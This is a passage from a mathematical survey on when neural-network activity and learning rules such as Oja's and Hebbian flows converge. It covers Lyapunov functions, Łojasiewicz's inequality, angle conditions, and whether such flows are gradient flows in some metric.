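In the derivative of the double sum with respect to x_i, c_ik and c_ki each appear with a factor ½. By symmetry they combine, which gives

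∂V/∂x_i = −d_i'(x_i)[b_i(x_i) − Σ_k c_ik d_k(x_k)].

The bracket is the one in the equation for x_i'. Multiplying by x_i' and summing gives

dV/dt = −Σ_i a_i d_i'[b_i − Σ_k c_ik d_k]² ≤ 0.

If every slope d_i' is positive, dV/dt is zero only at equilibria, so V is a strict Lyapunov function. In that case we can also write the flow as

x_i' = −(a_i/d_i') ∂V/∂x_i,

which is the gradient flow of V with each coordinate sped up or slowed down by its own positive factor. As with fixed learning rates, a change of coordinates turns this into an ordinary gradient flow. Vilela Mendes and Taborda Duarte (1992), in *Vector Fields and Neural Networks*, give the coordinates y_i = ∫√(d_i'/a_i)dx_i.

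### From a set of equilibria to a single one

Cohen and Grossberg applied LaSalle's principle to V, so they needed isolated equilibria to conclude that the activity approaches a single one. They conceded in their abstract that nobody had found a Lyapunov function for these systems whose equilibria could be analysed effectively.

Hirsch noted that vector fields typically have isolated equilibria, but that this is a less persuasive reason to assume them when the equations have a special form. As far as he knew, it was unresolved whether network equations typically have them. He also mentioned in a footnote that bounded trajectories of analytic gradient systems always converge, a theorem "for which I do not know a reference", although Łojasiewicz's work was by then 26 years old.

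Continua of equilibria arise easily in symmetric networks. Take two units with

x₁' = x₁(1 − x₁ − x₂), x₂' = x₂(1 − x₁ − x₂).

Every point with x₁ + x₂ = 1 is an equilibrium. The ratio x₁/x₂ stays constant, so a trajectory with positive activities moves along a ray toward this line, and each starting ratio leads to a different equilibrium.

The Lotka–Volterra system, a model of competing species, belongs to the Cohen–Grossberg class with a_i = x_i and d_i = x_i. *Convergence of a subclass of Cohen-Grossberg neural networks via the Lojasiewicz inequality* (Forti, 2008) proves that if the interactions are symmetric, every forward trajectory has finite length and converges to a single equilibrium, even if the equilibria are not isolated. The factor a_i = x_i becomes zero when a species dies out, but changing coordinates to y_i = 2√x_i removes this difficulty. The system becomes the gradient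 flow of the Lyapunov function V(y₁²/4, …, y_n²/4), which is a polynomial if the b_i are linear and is therefore analytic even where some y_i is zero. Łojasiewicz's theorem then covers every bounded trajectory, including those that end in extinction.

Forti and Tesi (2004), in *Absolute stability of analytic neural networks*, had already proved more generally that a network's trajectories have finite length and converge if it has a Lyapunov function and its activations, decay terms and other nonlinearities are analytic. They called this absolute stability because it holds for every choice of parameters and nonlinear functions within specified sets, including choices that create continua of equilibria. An engineer building a circuit from such a network therefore does not have to check its equilibria first. The theorem covers Hopfield's networks and a generalisation by Mathukumalli Vidyasagar.

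Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2015), in *Global Convergence of Analytic Neural Networks with Event-triggered Synaptic Feedbacks*, set out the argument for the model

x_i' = −δ_i x_i − ∂f/∂y_i(y) + I_i, y_i = g(λ_i x_i),

where f is any analytic function of the outputs, λ_i > 0 sets the steepness of unit i, and g(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). With f = −½Σw_ij y_i y_j this is Hopfield's network with symmetric weights. The energy is

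E(x) = f(y) + Σ_i (δ_i/λ_i)∫₀^(y_i) g^(−1)(s)ds − Σ_i I_i y_i,

and its derivative with respect to x_i is −λ_i g'(λ_i x_i)x_i'. The flow is therefore again ∇E with a positive factor in each coordinate, p_i = 1/(λ_i g'(λ_i x_i)).

Boundedness needs no separate assumption here. The outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the gradient of f is bounded, and once |x_i| is large enough the decay term −δ_i x_i pulls it back. In the bounded region that the trajectory enters, all the factors p_i lie between two positive numbers m and M. Then −dE/dt ≥ m‖∇E‖² and ‖x'‖ ≤ M‖∇E‖, so

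−dE/dt ≥ (m/M)‖∇E‖·‖x'‖.

For a gradient flow, the same relation holds with m/M = 1. The rest of Łojasiewicz's proof needs no change, except that the bound on the path's length grows by a factor of at most M/m. This factor can be large. The slope of g is 1/4 at zero and about 0.000045 at s = 10, so if a network has equal λ_i, with one unit near its threshold and another saturated at s = 10, M/m is at least 5,500.

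Lu and colleagues then let each unit use outdated signals from the others, refreshing them only when the resulting error exceeds a set fraction of the current speed. If the fraction is small enough, E still falls at least as fast as a constant times ‖x'‖², and the path still has finite length. The method can therefore tolerate errors in the vector field if they shrink as the network slows down.

The assumption of analytic activations excludes the cellular neural networks that Leon Chua and Lin Yang introduced in 1988 for signal processing. Each unit in these circuits connects only to its neighbours. Its output equals its activity between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range. Where the output is constant, its slope is zero, so the Cohen–Grossberg energy is no longer strict. Forti and Tesi first developed their finite-length method for the symmetric version of these networks. *Some extensions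 of a new method to analyze complete stability* (Forti, 2002) extends the method to more general piecewise-linear activations. *On absolute stability of convergence for nonlinear neural network models* (Di Marco, Forti and Tesi, 2003) covers symmetric networks with sigmoidal activations made of analytic pieces.

Forti and Tesi (2006), in *The Lojasiewicz exponent at an equilibrium*, showed that the exponent is 1/2 at every equilibrium of a symmetric cellular network, so every trajectory converges exponentially. This value is plausible because the energy is a quadratic function of finitely many outputs, and such functions have exponent 1/2 even when their critical points form a continuum. The harder part of the proof deals with outputs that reach the limits −1 and 1.

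### Connections that are not symmetric

Connections in the brain are seldom symmetric, and often only one of c_ik and c_ki is non-zero. Vilela Mendes and Taborda Duarte split the matrix of connections into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part. If the antisymmetric part is invertible, the field splits into a rescaled gradient and a Hamiltonian part, which on its own would conserve a second energy and keep the activity circulating. The two parts together can produce a stable oscillation. In their simplest case, reduced to two units, unit x excites unit y and y inhibits x:

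x' = βx − κx³ − cy, y' = βy − κy³ + cx.

When c is large compared with β, the activities circle the origin at an angular speed of about c, set by the antisymmetric connection, and a radius of about √(4β/(3κ)), set by the remaining terms. This network has no strict Lyapunov function, because the function's value would have to decrease all the way around the cycle and still return to where it started.

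Some non-symmetric networks also converge. Hirsch extended the Cohen–Grossberg theorem to networks built in stages, where each stage has symmetric internal connections and sends signals only to later stages, so the connection matrix is block triangular with symmetric diagonal blocks. He assumed that all equilibria are hyperbolic, meaning that no eigenvalue of the linearised flow has real part zero. He then constructed a strict Lyapunov function for the whole network by adding small multiples of the later stages' functions to that of the first. Hyperbolic equilibria are isolated, so the activity converges to one of them. The proof therefore relies on isolated equilibria, an assumption that Forti and Tesi removed for symmetric networks.

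Weak connections also suffice. Suppose that in Hopfield's equation the slopes of the g_k are at most s and the self-connections w_ii are non-negative. If

s(w_ii + ½Σ_(j≠i)(|w_ij| + |w_ji|)) < δ_i for every i,

then Hirsch shows that the distance between any two trajectories shrinks exponentially, so all of them converge to the same equilibrium. The condition involves only the connections of each unit, so it does not become stricter as the network grows. But a network with a single equilibrium cannot store several patterns for the same input. For networks of this kind, Hirsch uses the length of the remaining path as a strict Lyapunov function, which falls at the rate ‖x'‖. This reverses the order of Łojasiewicz's argument, because here one has to know that the path is finite before the function is defined.

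Other results depend on the signs of the connections. If all connections between different units are excitatory and every unit can influence every other, directly or through intermediaries, then almost every trajectory approaches the set of equilibria. Cycles may exist, but they are unstable. The same holds for some networks with inhibition, provided that there are finitely many equilibria, w_ij and w_ji never have opposite signs, and every directed loop contains an even number of inhibitory connections. Three units that all inhibit one another violate the last condition, and Hirsch notes that such a network can have an attracting cycle. These theorems use an ordering of the trajectories instead of an energy, and the activity may never settle from some exceptional starting points.

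### Oja's rule and principal components

Also in 1982, Erkki Oja proposed a learning rule for a single unit with weights w that responds to an input x with the output y = wᵀx. Hebb's rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, would add ηyx to the weights at each step, and the weights would grow without limit. Oja's rule adds ηy(x − yw) instead. Averaged over the inputs, with C the mean of xxᵀ, it becomes the flow

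w' = Cw − (wᵀCw)w.

In the notation w' = −F(w), the Jacobian of F is

(wᵀCw)I + 2w(Cw)ᵀ − C.

Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik stated in 1991 that Oja's flow is not a gradient flow. The flow is dw/dt = F(w) = Cw − (wᵀCw)w, where C is the input covariance matrix. If it were a gradient flow, the Jacobian of F would be symmetric for every w. The Jacobian is C − 2w(Cw)ᵀ − (wᵀCw)I, and its middle term is symmetric only if Cw is a multiple of w. For C = diag(2, 1), for example, ∂F₁/∂w₂ = −2w₁w₂ but ∂F₂/∂w₁ = −4w₁w₂.

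Yoshizawa, Helmke and Starkov (2001), in *Convergence Analysis for Principal Component Flows*, replied that it is one if lengths and angles in weight space are measured differently. Assume that C is positive definite, and let

f(w) = ¼(wᵀCw)² − ½wᵀC²w.

Then ∇f(w) = (wᵀCw)Cw − C²w = CF(w), so w' = −C^(−1)∇f(w). This is the gradient flow of f for the inner product aᵀCb. Equivalently, the rescaled weights v = C^(1/2)w follow v' = Cv − ‖v‖²v, whose Jacobian is symmetric. Baldi and Hornik considered only the standard inner product, so this does not contradict them. Because f is a polynomial whose fourth-degree term dominates far from the origin, trajectories are bounded, and each trajectory converges to a point by Łojasiewicz's theorem.

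A direct calculation also shows convergence for a single unit. In coordinates along the eigenvectors of C, with eigenvalues λ_i in decreasing order, w_i' = (λ_i − wᵀCw)w_i, so the ratio w_i/w₁ decays like e^(−(λ₁−λ_i)t). If λ₁ is strictly the largest eigenvalue and w₁ starts nonzero, the weights converge to a unit eigenvector for λ₁. For inputs with mean zero, this eigenvector is the first principal component, the direction in which the inputs vary most.

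Łojasiewicz's theorem is more useful when several units learn together. Let the columns of X be the weight vectors of k units. Oja's generalisation, X' = (I − XXᵀ)CX, finds the subspace spanned by the first k principal components, but if X is an equilibrium then so is XQ for every orthogonal matrix Q. For k ≥ 2 its non-zero equilibria therefore always form continua. Yoshizawa and colleagues treat the more general flow

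X' = CXD − XDXᵀCX,

where D is another symmetric positive-definite matrix. They show that it is the gradient flow of an analytic function for the inner product tr(CΩ₁DΩ₂ᵀ), and that every solution converges to a single equilibrium. Earlier papers on such flows had mostly analysed stability near the equilibria.

The choice of D determines what the network learns. With D = I, the flow is Oja's, and the point it reaches within the continuum depends on the starting weights. If D is diagonal with distinct positive entries in decreasing order and C has distinct eigenvalues, the only asymptotically stable equilibria are those whose columns are the first k unit eigenvectors of C, in order and up to sign. All the equilibria are then non-degenerate, so the set of starting points that flow to unstable ones has volume zero. Each unit therefore learns its own principal component from almost every starting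 point. This result is much stronger than what Łojasiewicz's theorem provides, and it comes from calculating the Hessian at every equilibrium.

In *Corrections to "Convergence Analysis for Principal Component Flows"*, Yoshizawa, Helmke and Starkov (2002) fixed a step in which Absil had found an error. They had assumed that CₓD + DCₓ, where Cₓ = XᵀCX, has no negative eigenvalues, but it can have them even though Cₓ and D do not. The error affected an extra equation for the equilibria, which they replaced using a different Lyapunov function. It did not affect the proof of convergence to a point.

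The change of inner product requires C to be symmetric. If C = I + aJ, where J rotates the plane by 90° and a ≠ 0, Oja's flow becomes w' = (1 − ‖w‖²)w + aJw. Every trajectory except the one at the origin approaches the unit circle and keeps going around it forever. *Global Convergence of Oja’s Component Flow for General Square Matrices and Its Applications* (2025) describes the conditions for convergence with non-symmetric matrices as still not fully understood.

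### Activity and Hebbian weights together

When activity and weights change at the same time, symmetry matters twice, in the connections and in the learning rule. A simple model with outputs y_i = g(x_i) is

x_i' = −x_i + Σ_j w_ij y_j + I_i, w_ij' = −w_ij + y_i y_j.

The second equation is Hebb's rule with a decay term. Let

E = −½Σ_(i,j) w_ij y_i y_j + ¼Σ_(i,j) w_ij² + Σ_i[∫₀^(y_i) g^(−1)(s)ds − I_i y_i].

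Its derivatives are

∂E/∂w_ij = −½w_ij' and ∂E/∂x_i = −g'(x_i)[−x_i + ½Σ_j(w_ij + w_ji)y_j + I_i].

If the weights are symmetric, the bracket equals x_i', and E falls at the rate Σg'(x_i)x_i'² + ½Σw_ij'². The learning rule preserves this symmetry because y_i y_j = y_j y_i, and any initial difference between w_ij and w_ji decays like e^(−t). If g is the logistic function, activities and weights stay bounded and E is analytic. The argument for fixed weights therefore extends to the joint flow, and a symmetric network converges to a single point.

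The second derivative contains only the average of w_ij and w_ji, so E also falls for non-symmetric weights if the activity equation uses this average in place of w_ij. *Application of gradient-like dynamics to neural networks* (1994) gives the same two conditions for stable learning in a three-layer network with feedback between adjacent layers: either the learned weights are symmetric, or the activity depends only on their symmetric part.

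Vilela Mendes and Taborda Duarte had warned that a network coupled to Hebbian learning is no longer equivalent to a gradient system, even with symmetric connections, and that learning may oscillate. Their more general Hebbian rule replaces y_i y_j with a product of two different functions, one for the receiving unit and one for the sending unit, and lets each connection have its own rates. This rule need not keep the weights symmetric, and it is generally not the derivative of the energy function governing the network's activity.

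Centorrino (2025) analyses neural activity and Hebbian learning together using contraction theory, which gives conditions under which all trajectories approach one another exponentially, as in Hirsch's result for weak connections. The argument based on the energy E also requires constant input. If the input changes with time, dE/dt gains the term −ΣI_i'y_i, which can be positive, so a network that learns from a changing stream of examples may never settle.

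## Convergence for vector fields that are not gradients, 1998–2012

Łojasiewicz's proof uses the gradient flow equation only to replace ‖∇f‖² with ‖∇f‖·‖u'‖. The proof for analytic neural networks replaced this equality with the inequality −dE/dt ≥ (m/M)‖∇E‖·‖x'‖, and the rest of the argument still worked. Many other flows satisfy an inequality of this kind for some function E, even if no change of coordinates turns them into gradient flows. In 1998, Haraux and Jendoubi proved convergence for one such class, second-order flows with friction. General theorems followed between 2007 and 2012.

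### The angle condition

For a flow u' = −F(u) and a differentiable function E, the angle condition is

⟨∇E(u), F(u)⟩ ≥ c‖∇E(u)‖·‖F(u)‖

for some c > 0 and all u near the limit set. Where neither vector is zero, this means that the cosine of the angle between them is at least c. A gradient flow has c = 1. With c = 0.1, the two directions may differ by up to 84°.

The condition depends on the direction of F but not on its magnitude. Multiplying F by a positive function changes how fast the weights move, but not their path or the angle. A constant E satisfies the condition for every flow, because both sides are zero, so the convergence theorem also requires that F(u) = 0 wherever ∇E(u) = 0.

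Now let E be analytic and u(t) bounded. The angle condition makes E(u(t)) non-increasing, and we can again take its limit to be zero. If E reaches zero, ⟨∇E, F⟩ = 0 from then on. By the angle condition, either ∇E or F is then zero, and in both cases F is zero and the weights have stopped. Otherwise E stays positive. Łojasiewicz's inequality, with constant c₁, gives

−d/dt E^θ = θE^(θ−1)⟨∇E, F⟩ ≥ cθE^(θ−1)‖∇E‖·‖F‖ ≥ cc₁θ‖u'‖,

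and integrating gives

length of the path after time t ≤ E(u(t))^θ/(cc₁θ).

The bound is the one for gradient flows multiplied by 1/c, so the weights again converge to a single point.

Lageman proved this theorem in 2007. It also covers continuously differentiable tame functions, and a companion result covers algorithms that take discrete steps. *Application of the Lojasiewicz-Simon gradient inequality to gradient-like evolution equations* (Chill, Haraux and Jendoubi, 2009) proves a version for infinite-dimensional spaces. This version assumes the angle condition only along the trajectory and measures both E' and u' in a weak norm. If the trajectory stays in a compact set, convergence in the weak norm implies convergence in the stronger one.

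*Convergence to equilibrium of relatively compact solutions to evolution equations* (Bárta, 2014) shows that the inequalities need to hold only in a ball around one limit point φ, not near the whole limit set. Suppose that −d/dt E^θ ≥ k‖u'‖ whenever u(t) is within ρ of φ. Then E^θ/k bounds the distance the trajectory can still travel while it stays in the ball. Because the trajectory keeps returning close to φ and E^θ tends to zero, at some time this bound and the distance to φ are both below ρ/2. From then on, the trajectory cannot travel far enough to leave the ball, so it converges, and its limit must be φ.

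In finite dimensions, this argument works without assuming that the trajectory is bounded. A trajectory without a limit point moves off to infinity, so if E is analytic and the angle condition holds on every bounded region, the weights either converge to a point or grow without bound. The weights of a classifier trained with cross-entropy may grow without bound.

*On Gradient like Properties of Population games, Learning models* (2014) applies the theorem to learning models whose state is the share of a population using each strategy. If the Lyapunov function is analytic and satisfies the angle condition, every limit set that meets the interior of the set of states is a single point. For one family, Gibbs systems with a symmetric matrix in their definition, every solution converges to an equilibrium.

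### How much turning the proof allows

The spiral flow F(u) = u + aJu, where J is the quarter turn of the plane, shows how the bound depends on the angle. With E = ½‖u‖², the cosine is 1/√(1 + a²) everywhere except at the origin. Since ‖∇E‖ = √2·E^(1/2), Łojasiewicz's inequality holds with θ = 1/2 and c₁ = √2, and the length bound from a starting point u₀ is

√(1 + a²)‖u₀‖.

This is exactly the length of the spiral, because the speed at time t is √(1 + a²)‖u₀‖e^(−t). For a = 3, F makes an angle of about 72° with the gradient, and the weights travel √10, or about 3.16, times the straight-line distance to the origin. The radius shrinks by a factor of about 8.1 in one full turn. A larger a does not slow the decay of the radius, because the higher speed offsets the larger angle.

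The same reasoning works for u' = −A∇E(u) with any constant matrix A such that ⟨v, Av⟩ > 0 for all non-zero v. The ratio ⟨v, Av⟩/(‖v‖·‖Av‖) is continuous on the unit sphere, so it has a positive minimum there, which can serve as c. If E is analytic, every bounded trajectory converges, whether or not A is symmetric. A may also vary continuously with u if it satisfies the same inequality at every point of the limit set.

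If A is symmetric and its eigenvalues lie between m and M, a form of Kantorovich's inequality gives a cosine of at least 2√(mM)/(m + M), which is much better than the ratio m/M in the proof for analytic neural networks. In the Hopfield network with one saturated unit, M/m was at least 5,500. At exactly 5,500, the length bound grows by a factor of 37 instead of 5,500.

The choice of E can decide whether the angle condition holds. In *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, Bárta writes the heat equation on an interval as u_n' = −n²u_n, where u_n is the size of the n-th sine wave in the temperature. For E = ½Σn²u_n², the flow is an ordinary gradient flow, so the cosine is 1. The function E = ½Σu_n² also decreases, but with N waves its smallest cosine is 2N/(N² + 1), which tends to zero as N grows. With infinitely many waves, no positive c satisfies the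 condition, although every wave still decays exponentially.

### Letting the cosine tend to zero

The proof has some room to spare. Haraux and Jendoubi replace the angle condition with

⟨∇E(u), F(u)⟩ ≥ c‖∇E(u)‖^β·‖F(u)‖, where β ≥ 1.

For β > 1 the cosine may tend to zero near the limit set, but no faster than a constant times ‖∇E‖^(β−1). Their theorem concerns a bounded solution u(t) for which, from some time on, this inequality holds, E(u(t)) ≥ 0 and ‖∇E‖ ≥ c₁E^(1−θ). As before, F must be zero wherever ∇E is. If

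β(1 − θ) < 1,

the solution converges to a single point.

The number β(1 − θ) appears when one measures how much E falls per unit of distance instead of per unit of time. This fall is ⟨∇E, F⟩/‖F‖, and the two inequalities make it at least cc₁^β·E^(β(1−θ)). The remaining length is therefore at most the integral of 1/(cc₁^β·z^(β(1−θ))) from z = 0 to z = E(u(t)). The integral is finite exactly when the power of z is below 1. With η = 1 − β(1 − θ), it equals

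E(u(t))^η/(ηcc₁^β).

The theorem requires θ to exceed 1 − 1/β. An analytic E always has a positive exponent, so it meets this condition for β = 1 even when the value of θ is unknown. For a larger β, one needs a lower bound on θ. The theorem allows any β below 2 when θ = 1/2, but only β below 4/3 when θ = 1/4. For the two-weight network, the general bound on polynomials gave only θ ≥ 1/32, which would allow β below 32/31. Haraux and Jendoubi need the extension to β > 1 for flows whose friction fades faster than their speed.

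A rate of convergence requires one more assumption, because the angle contains no information about speed. If also ‖F‖ ≥ c₂E^(1−θ) for some c₂ > 0, the distance to the limit decays exponentially when β = θ/(1 − θ), and otherwise at least as fast as

t^(−(1 − β(1−θ))/(β(1−θ) − θ)).

Since θ ≤ 1/2 and β ≥ 1, the exponential case occurs only when θ = 1/2 and β = 1. For β = 1 and θ < 1/2, the formula becomes t^(−θ/(1−2θ)), the rate for gradient flows.

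### An analytic flow that circles forever

A strict analytic Lyapunov function is not enough without some control of the angle. Take polar coordinates r and φ in the plane, let s = r − 1, and consider the flow

s' = −s³, φ' = s²

outside the unit circle. Every point of the circle is an equilibrium. Let E = s²/2. It falls at the rate s⁴, so it decreases everywhere off the circle. Both E and the vector field are analytic near the circle, and ‖∇E‖ = s = √2·E^(1/2), so Łojasiewicz's inequality holds with the best exponent, θ = 1/2.

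The solution is s(t) = s₀/√(1 + 2s₀²t), which tends to zero. The angle is

φ(t) = φ(0) + ½ log(1 + 2s₀²t),

which grows without limit. The limit set is the whole circle, and each turn eventually takes e^(4π), or about 287,000, times as long as the one before.

The motion has speed s³ towards the circle and rs² along it, so the cosine of its angle with −∇E is s/√(r² + s²), or about s near the circle. This is proportional to ‖∇E‖, so β = 2 and β(1 − θ) = 1, which is just outside the range the theorem covers. E falls by about s² = 2E per unit of distance, so the distance travelled as E tends to zero is given by the integral of 1/(2z) down to zero, which is infinite.

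Slowing the rotation slightly restores convergence. Dividing φ' by s' gives the change of angle per unit change of s, so the total angle can be calculated exactly:

| φ' | Cosine near the circle | β | β(1 − θ) | Total angle turned from s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s² | s | 2 | 1 | infinite |
| s^(5/2) | √s | 3/2 | 3/4 | 1 radian |
| s³ | 1/√2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.25 radians |

The flow with φ' = s^(5/2) also shows why the theorem needs its extra assumption for the rate. With β = 3/2 and θ = 1/2, the formula would give a distance to the limit that decays like 1/t. But near the circle ‖F‖ is only about s^(5/2), which is much smaller than E^(1/2), so the extra assumption fails. The length bound still applies with η = 1/4, so the distance is at most a constant times E^(1/4), which decays like t^(−1/4). The remaining angle is 2√s, so the distance does decay at this slower rate.

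### A condition with a general function

Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012), in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, combined the angle condition and Łojasiewicz's inequality in a single inequality. In the restatement by Bárta, it is

Θ(|E(u) − E(φ)|) ≤ ⟨∇E(u), F(u)⟩/‖F(u)‖

for u near a limit point φ, at points where F is not zero. Θ is a continuous function, positive away from zero, whose reciprocal has a finite integral near zero. The right side is again the fall of E per unit of distance, so the remaining length is at most the integral of 1/Θ from zero to the current value of E − E(φ). Powers z^p with p < 1 give the theorem of Haraux and Jendoubi, but other functions are allowed too.

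For example, let φ' = s²/(log s)² in the flow above, with s < 1. No β below 2 works, because the cosine, about s(log s)², is eventually smaller than any constant times s^(β−1). Yet Θ(z) can be a constant times z(log z)², and the flow converges, though very slowly. The angle left to turn is 1/log(1/s), so to bring it below 0.01 radians, s must fall to e^(−100), which takes about 4 × 10⁸⁶ units of time.

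Bárta notes that any trajectory of finite length that never returns to an earlier point satisfies an estimate of this type, with the length of the remaining path as the function. This does not help to prove convergence without a way to find a suitable E from the learning rule.

A flow can also converge along a path of infinite length. McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux, in *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems*, consider the flow

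x' = −y − x³, y' = x − y³.

With E = ½(x² + y²), E falls at the rate x⁴ + y⁴, and the origin is the only equilibrium, so every trajectory converges to the origin by LaSalle's principle. Near the origin, the speed is about equal to the distance ρ from it, but ρ shrinks only like t^(−1/2), so the length of the path up to time t is of order √t. The total length is therefore infinite, and the finite-length method cannot succeed for this flow with any choice of E. For this E, the cosine is of order ρ², which gives β = 3 and β(1 − θ) = 3/2.

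### Every such flow is a gradient flow in some metric

The title of the 2012 paper by Bárta, Chill and Fašangová, "Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system", suggests a much simpler route to convergence. They call E strict if ⟨∇E(u), F(u)⟩ > 0 wherever F(u) ≠ 0. This condition is stronger than requiring that E stay constant only at equilibria, and it excludes the energy of the ball rolling with friction. Adding a small correction to that energy makes it strict.

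A Riemannian metric assigns a symmetric positive-definite matrix G(u) to each point u and defines the inner product of small steps x and y from that point as xᵀG(u)y. The gradient of E in this metric is G(u)^(−1)∇E(u). For Oja's rule, a single constant matrix G was enough to make the flow a gradient flow. Bárta, Chill and Fašangová proved that for every continuous vector field F with a strict Lyapunov function E, there is a metric on the set where F ≠ 0 in which F is the gradient of E.

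The metric has an explicit formula. At a point u, split a vector x into a multiple of F and a remainder x₀ along which E does not change to first order:

x₀ = x − (⟨∇E, x⟩/⟨∇E, F⟩)F.

Then define

⟨x, y⟩_g = ⟨x₀, y₀⟩ + ⟨∇E, x⟩⟨∇E, y⟩/⟨∇E, F⟩.

This metric is positive definite because ⟨∇E, F⟩ > 0. For x = F the remainder x₀ is zero, so ⟨F, y⟩_g = ⟨∇E, y⟩ for every y, which means by definition that F is the gradient of E with respect to g. The metric makes F perpendicular to the level sets of E and gives it the squared length ⟨∇E, F⟩. Any other inner product of x₀ and y₀ could replace ⟨x₀, y₀⟩, so there are many such metrics.

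For the spiral flow, let e be the unit vector from the origin towards u and n = Je the unit vector perpendicular to it. In these directions, the matrix of the metric has rows

(1 + a², −a) and (−a, 1).

Multiplying the metric's matrix by F = ‖u‖(e + an) gives ‖u‖e = u, which is ∇E. The matrix entries do not depend on the distance to the origin, but the directions e and n turn with u. For a = 3, the metric multiplies the squared length of a horizontal step by 10 at points on the horizontal axis and by 1 at points on the vertical axis, however close these points are to the origin, so the metric has no limit at the origin.

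### Why the metric does not prove convergence

The metric exists only where F ≠ 0, but convergence depends on what happens as F tends to zero. The circling flow s' = −s³, φ' = s² never settles, even though it is a gradient flow of E = s²/2 in a suitable metric everywhere outside the unit circle. E satisfies Łojasiewicz's inequality with θ = 1/2 for ordinary lengths. In the new metric, however, the gradient has length √⟨∇E, F⟩ = s² = 2E, so the inequality holds for no positive exponent. The smooth loss with a spiral trajectory had the same defect, since its gradient was about as large as the loss itself.

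A flow can be a gradient flow along its entire path and still end up circling at a steady speed. An example is Oja's flow with a rotation term, w' = (1 − ‖w‖²)w + aJw. Off the unit circle and away from the origin, E = ¼(1 − ‖w‖²)² decreases at the rate ‖w‖²(1 − ‖w‖²)² > 0, so the theorem provides a metric on that region in which the flow is the gradient flow of E. A trajectory that starts in the region stays there because it approaches the circle but doesn't reach it in finite time.

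The metric does help if it distorts lengths by a bounded amount. The relevant measure is the condition number of G(u), the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. If ψ is the angle between F and ∇E, Kantorovich's inequality implies that every symmetric positive-definite G with GF = ∇E has a condition number of at least

(1 + sin ψ)/(1 − sin ψ),

and some G attains this value. The condition numbers can therefore stay bounded near the limit set exactly when the cosine of ψ stays above a positive constant. So a change of metric with bounded distortion is available exactly when the angle condition holds, and the finite-length proof then works directly, without the metric.

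For the spiral with a = 3, the smallest possible condition number is about 38, while the formula above gives about 119. Neither number varies from point to point. For the circling flow, the smallest possible condition number is about 4/s², which is 40,000 at s = 0.01 and tends to infinity as points approach the circle.

### Extending the metric to an equilibrium

Bárta, Chill and Fašangová left open whether the metric can extend to the equilibria. Bílý (2014), in *Transformations of ODEs into gradient systems in stationary points*, looked for conditions under which it extends continuously to an isolated equilibrium. Brooks and Maas (2022), in *Characterisation of gradient flows for a given functional*, found necessary and sufficient conditions for a smooth metric, provided the second derivative of E is invertible at each equilibrium and F and ∇E are analytic there in suitable coordinates.

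The main restriction comes from differentiating the equation G(u)F(u) = ∇E(u) at an equilibrium, which we can place at 0. Since F(0) = 0, the derivative of G drops out, leaving

G(0)F'(0) = E''(0),

where F'(0) is the Jacobian of F and E''(0) the Hessian of E. If F'(0) is invertible, this fixes G(0) as E''(0)F'(0)^(−1), which must be symmetric and positive definite. When E has a single critical point, its minimum, Brooks and Maas state the condition in terms of the inner product given by the Hessian. In that inner product, F'(0) has to be symmetric and positive.

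Some flows fail this condition for every choice of E. Bárta proves that if F'(0) is invertible and has a non-real eigenvalue, no continuous metric G on any neighbourhood of 0 makes F the gradient of a twice continuously differentiable Lyapunov function E. Such a metric would give F'(0) = G(0)^(−1)E''(0). This matrix has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix G(0)^(−1/2)E''(0)G(0)^(−1/2), so its eigenvalues would all be real.

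The spiral flow has F'(0) = I + aJ, with eigenvalues 1 + ai and 1 − ai. Because these are not real when a is non-zero, no change of metric turns the flow into a gradient flow near the origin, although its trajectories converge exponentially and satisfy the angle condition. Flows with weak friction spiral into their equilibria in the same way. Convergence therefore does not require a gradient structure that includes the equilibrium.

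Markov chains provide another example. In a Markov chain, a system jumps at random between states, and the probabilities of the states follow a linear flow. If every state can lead to every other, the relative entropy, which measures how far these probabilities are from equilibrium, decreases along the flow. Brooks and Maas recount a theorem of Dietert that the flow can be a gradient flow of this entropy only if the chain is reversible, meaning that at equilibrium jumps from x to y are as frequent as jumps from y to x. A chain that cycles through three states in a fixed order, at rate 1, is not reversible. Its flow has eigenvalues (−3 ± i√3)/2, so by Bárta's result the flow can't be a gradient flow of any other smooth Lyapunov function either. The probabilities still converge to 1/3 each.

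A poor choice of E can prevent the extension even when the flow is an ordinary gradient flow. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (Surace, Pfister and colleagues, 2018) gives the example x' = −x with E = x⁴. The only possible metric is 4x², which is zero at the equilibrium and so is not a metric there. The ordinary metric works with E = ½x². The finite-length proof succeeds with either function, since on a line the cosine is always 1. But x⁴ has θ = 1/4, which gives only the rate t^(−1/2), although the solution decays like e^(−t).

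The results on extension mostly assume that F'(0) or the Hessian of E is invertible, which makes the equilibria isolated. In that case, convergence already follows from LaSalle's principle. Wide networks usually have continua of minima, where the Hessian of the loss is singular, so these results do not show whether a suitable metric exists there. The angle condition does not require invertibility.

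### Matrices that are not symmetric

The obstacle at the equilibrium comes from the symmetry of G. McLachlan and colleagues had already written flows with a Lyapunov function in a form that does not require symmetry. In the notation u' = −F(u), their formula is F = A∇E with

A = (⟨∇E, F⟩I + F∇Eᵀ − ∇E Fᵀ)/‖∇E‖².

Multiplying by ∇E makes the first and third terms cancel and leaves F. The sum of the last two terms is antisymmetric, so it contributes nothing to ⟨v, Av⟩, which equals ‖v‖²⟨∇E, F⟩/‖∇E‖². This quantity is positive for nonzero v wherever E decreases.

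For the spiral flow, the formula gives A = I + aJ at every point, so A extends to the origin. In general, the size of the symmetric part of A divided by the norm of A equals the cosine of the angle between F and ∇E. For the circling flow, this ratio tends to zero as the weights approach the circle, so the antisymmetric part, which moves the weights along the level sets of E, dominates there.

McLachlan and colleagues designed numerical methods that preserve the decrease of E by replacing ∇E with a discrete gradient, a vector whose inner product with a step equals the exact change in E over that step. If −A is negative definite, E then decreases at every step that moves the weights, whatever the step size. Each step requires solving an equation for the new weights, unlike a step of gradient descent.

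### What it means to call a learning rule gradient descent

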